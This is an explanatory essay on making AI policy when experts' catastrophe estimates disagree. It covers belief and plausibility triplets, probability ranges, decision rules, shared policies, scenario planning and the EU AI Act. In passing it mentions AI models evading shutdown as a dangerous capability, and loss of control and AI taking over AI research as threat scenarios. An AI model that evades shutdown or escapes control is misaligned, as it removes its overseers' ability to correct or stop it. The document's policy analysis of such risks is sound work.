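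## Can policy be made without agreeing on one number?

Governments must decide what to do about AI while people still disagree widely about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's was 20%. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe the risk, or to choose a policy, without agreeing on a single probability.

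### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much the speaker doesn't know. Lohn imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. There are at least three reasonable estimates of the probability that the next roll will be a star.

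Belief measures the evidence in favour. Only one side certainly has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. You could also assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, which gives a probability of 1/3. If you had seen all six sides, the three figures would be the same.

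Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed this approach in the 1960s and 1970s. Unlike ordinary probability, it allows partial belief in a claim without assigning the remaining belief to its opposite. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. That justifies an 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because the accusation gives the jury no information if the witness is unreliable.

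For AI, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to one: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C ÷ (C + N). Two experts who both say 25% could mean very different things:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
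| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the triplet in the top row claims to know everything relevant, so more research would not change the estimate. Research could change the estimate a lot for an expert with the other triplet, who knows almost nothing.

Lohn also shows that the two sides in the 2023 project could have held the same belief in catastrophe. Their initial medians of 0.1% and 25% fit the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree that there is hardly any evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much there is against one. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their beliefs differed too.

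Anyone who needs a probability still has to choose a prior. Lohn's formula assumes the unknown resembles the known. If you instead gave each unseen side of the die an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 42%, and Laplace's rule would make it 37%. For the triplet with 99.6% ignorance, splitting the ignorance evenly raises the probability from 25% to almost 50%.

Combining experts requires even more assumptions. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and combines their answers in several ways:

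| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe | 32% | 100% |
| Neither has any ignorance, and the analyst sets their conflict aside (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same, but the analyst counts their conflict as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| Each is only 30% reliable (Dempster's rule) | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each is only 30% reliable, and both studied the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

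The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because the rule in effect starts from 50%, so a 15% estimate counts as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had instead started from 1% and raised their estimates because of independent evidence, Bayes' theorem would combine their 15% and 20% into about 81%.

Lohn calls these varying results an important shortcoming, and accepts that belief and plausibility are as hard to estimate accurately as probability. The proposal is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems well worth doing, because it would show whether a high number comes from evidence or from a lack of it. Lohn notes that high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy, but they need careful handling, because someone who knew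 nothing about a danger would have to call it 100% plausible.

### A range of probabilities

Another approach, called imprecise probability, replaces a single prior with a range. The statistician Peter Walley set out a full theory of it in 1991. A government that can't choose between the economist's 0.1% and the engineer's 20% would keep the whole range between them and update every value in it by Bayes' theorem. After a finding with a likelihood ratio of five, the range would run from about 0.5% to 56%.

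A range of probabilities shows disagreement that an average would hide, but a very wide range makes it hard to learn from evidence. If a government starts with every probability between 0 and 100%, it will still have that whole range after any evidence short of proof, because some of its starting probabilities were so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely changes them.

A wide range of probabilities may also leave the decision unsettled. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and halves the probability, p, of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of L units. On average it saves p × L ÷ 2, so it is worth adopting when L is greater than 2 ÷ p. The loss has to exceed about 1,667 units at the sceptics' 0.12%, but only 10 at the concerned group's 20%. A government whose range runs from 0.12% to 20% should therefore reject the policy if the loss is below 10 units and adopt it if the loss is above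 1,667. For losses in between, the policy is worth adopting at some probabilities in the range but not at others.

The government then needs a rule for choosing within the range, and theorists have proposed many. These four are simple enough to compare:

| Rule | Probability the government acts on | Loss above which it adopts the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the highest probability | 20% | 10 units |
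| Use the average of the two ends | 10.06% | 20 units |
| Use the geometric mean of the two ends | 1.5% | 129 units |
| Change nothing unless every probability favours it | 0.12% | 1,667 units |

The dispute is now over the right rule instead of the right probability, with the same consequences for policy. A Bayesian would add that the government has chosen a number anyway. If the loss is 1,000 units and the government rejects the policy, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, unless it doubts that the policy would halve the risk.

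This objection shows that ranges don't remove the need for judgement, but a rule for acting on a range can reflect values rather than a belief about AI. Officials might adopt a restriction only if it is justified at every probability in the range, because they think the state needs an especially good reason to restrict people. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of legitimacy. Others might plan for the highest probability because a mistake would be irreversible. The two groups can argue openly about those values without either claiming to have measured the risk.

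In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the more cautious choice, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside therefore needs much better evidence than someone who wants it taken seriously.

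One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that people could then block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade critics who think those probabilities have no basis. The principle also gives less guidance when the precaution itself might be dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI probably would be.

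### What both sides could support

The threshold also depends on how well a policy works and what else it does. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Required audits of AI companies might cut the risk by a hundredth of its current level, while slowing useful products enough to cost 10,000 lives. An international halt might cut the risk in half but delay medical progress at a cost of 12 million lives, about 2% of all deaths in ten years. These costs and effects are invented, but they show which kinds of policy depend on the probability:

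| Policy | Lives lost through delay | Expected lives saved at 0.12% | Expected lives saved at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 10,000 | 96,000 | 16 million |
| Halt | 12 million | 4.8 million | 800 million |

Both sides should support the audits, but only the concerned side should support the halt. If the halt would lead to 3 million deaths instead, even the median sceptic should favour it. An argument about a policy's effects can therefore matter as much as an argument about p(doom). The sceptic with the lowest estimate in the 2023 project ended at one in a million, and at that probability the audits would save only 80 lives on average. That person could still support them for a different reason, such as catching security flaws or fraud.

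People with very different expectations about AI agree on several policies. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. They all want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on alignment. They also agree that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret.

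Some of their shared forecasts now look wrong. They didn't expect AI to be discovering new science independently by early 2029, but it was already solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. This hardly weakens the case for the policies, since audits and expert officials are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The think tank CFG used the same idea to select twenty policy options for Europe that it judged would perform well in all five of its AI scenarios.

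The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement". People agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It works well until someone has to decide how much to spend or how far a policy should go. The *AI 2027* researchers think alignment is essential for very powerful AI because other controls will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor treating "speculative" risks as a separate, lower-priority category.

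A halt is much harder to agree on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could still use current, safe applications. Much of the proposal's downside is the lost benefits of more advanced AI, so whether someone supports it depends heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

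AI companies have tried to avoid this problem with "if-then commitments", in which they agree in advance on what they will do if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen. But *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one.

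People may also disagree about the "then", the response that follows. In the 2023 project, the sceptic Blake's risk estimate would have risen only from 0.20% to 0.22% if testers found that AI models could evade shutdown. For a policy that halves the risk, Blake's threshold would have fallen from 1,000 units to 909, and that of Yael, on the concerned side, from 8.7 to 6.6. They could easily agree to watch for the ability to evade shutdown and still disagree about an expensive response once it appeared.

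### Starting from scenarios

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The median sceptic's estimate of a 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 averages about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is high enough to qualify. The two-year limit is therefore the bigger obstacle to including that risk.

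Officials can correctly identify a kind of danger without preparing for the form it takes. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease, such as Covid-19, that people could spread without symptoms.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking which capabilities a government would need in many different crises, whatever their probabilities. They consider four kinds of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they create eight scenarios by varying three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then judge whether each government capability would help, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

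In a small pilot, most decision rules ranked capabilities similarly. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top whether the aim was to avoid regret or to keep capabilities that nothing else could replace. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing AI systems already in use came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. If most rules still produce similar rankings in a larger study, governments could start preparing before they agree on a probability or on how cautious to be. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and considers the rankings tentative.

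The method still involves weighting. Counting the share of scenarios in which a capability helps gives every scenario the same weight, much as an even prior would, so the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of American emergency planners who used 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and ended up with a list of capabilities skewed towards terrorism. A ranking also doesn't show how much a government should spend.

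Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose writing scenarios first and adding numbers afterwards. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process with new stories. The researchers want to expand the list of dangers beyond those that have already happened, which addresses von Hippel's worry that reactor analysts might have missed something important.

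Their model is an exercise in which the US government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. These details let insurers estimate their losses from a disaster that had never happened. But the government asked them only what the attack would cost, not how likely it was, so the exercise doesn't show that insurers can estimate the probability of an AI disaster, which is the disputed part of the risk.

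Adding detail makes a story's probability easier to estimate but also lowers it, even though people may find the story more convincing, as they did with Linda the bank teller. Adding up the probabilities of separate stories also leaves out every catastrophe that nobody imagined. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't eliminate this uncertainty, but they think it could restrain both complacency and excessive pessimism, because an underwriter has to say how probable each story is.

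Most organisations still use more familiar methods. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviews some 370 publications on risk management and concludes that probability remains the dominant way to represent uncertainty and that many fields make little practical use of the alternatives.

### What "probability" means in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the "probability of an occurrence of ..." and the severity of that harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that this definition leaves open what probability means and how to combine it with severity.

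One ambiguity is which event to count. Suppose an AI system harms someone once in 10 million conversations and has a billion conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.00001% per conversation, but harm at some point during the year is practically certain.

Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist may estimate the probability of harms that haven't happened yet at zero, while a Bayesian who starts with a prior will give a higher figure. Even people who agree to use a range can choose its upper end to be cautious or its lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. A government with imprecise probabilities has to make the same choice.

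The choice of method matters because companies carry out many of the assessments themselves. Some uses of AI count as high-risk by default, but a company can avoid that label if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation suits them. A company that reports observed frequencies has a reason to collect little data, because harm it doesn't observe counts as zero.

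Requiring an upper bound would reverse that incentive. If a company runs 100 tests without seeing any harm, the observed frequency is zero, but the 95% upper bound is about 3%. After 1,000 harmless tests, the frequency is still zero, but the bound has fallen to about 0.3%. The company would therefore need to run more tests to justify a low figure. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would also make it harder for a company to rely only on the interpretation that suits it.

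They argue that the Act already puts severity first. Multiplying probability by severity could make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor. The Act instead bans some uses, such as most live facial recognition by police in public places, because of how seriously they interfere with people's rights. Probability is considered later, for example when a company argues that its particular system is unlikely to do harm. This reduces the need for a probability estimate at the start, though someone still has to decide which harms are severe and whether a described danger is realistic.

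Companies that develop the most advanced AI models can meet their legal duties in the EU by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment of a risk. It also asks companies to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and lets them give a range of dates or a probability distribution, provided they explain their assumptions.

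The code still uses probability. CSET explains that companies have to develop scenarios, model how each might unfold, and estimate the probability and severity of every major risk they identify. They also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, which must be clear and measurable, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Two companies with the same evidence about similar models could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, but regulators could at least see which assumptions they disagreed about.
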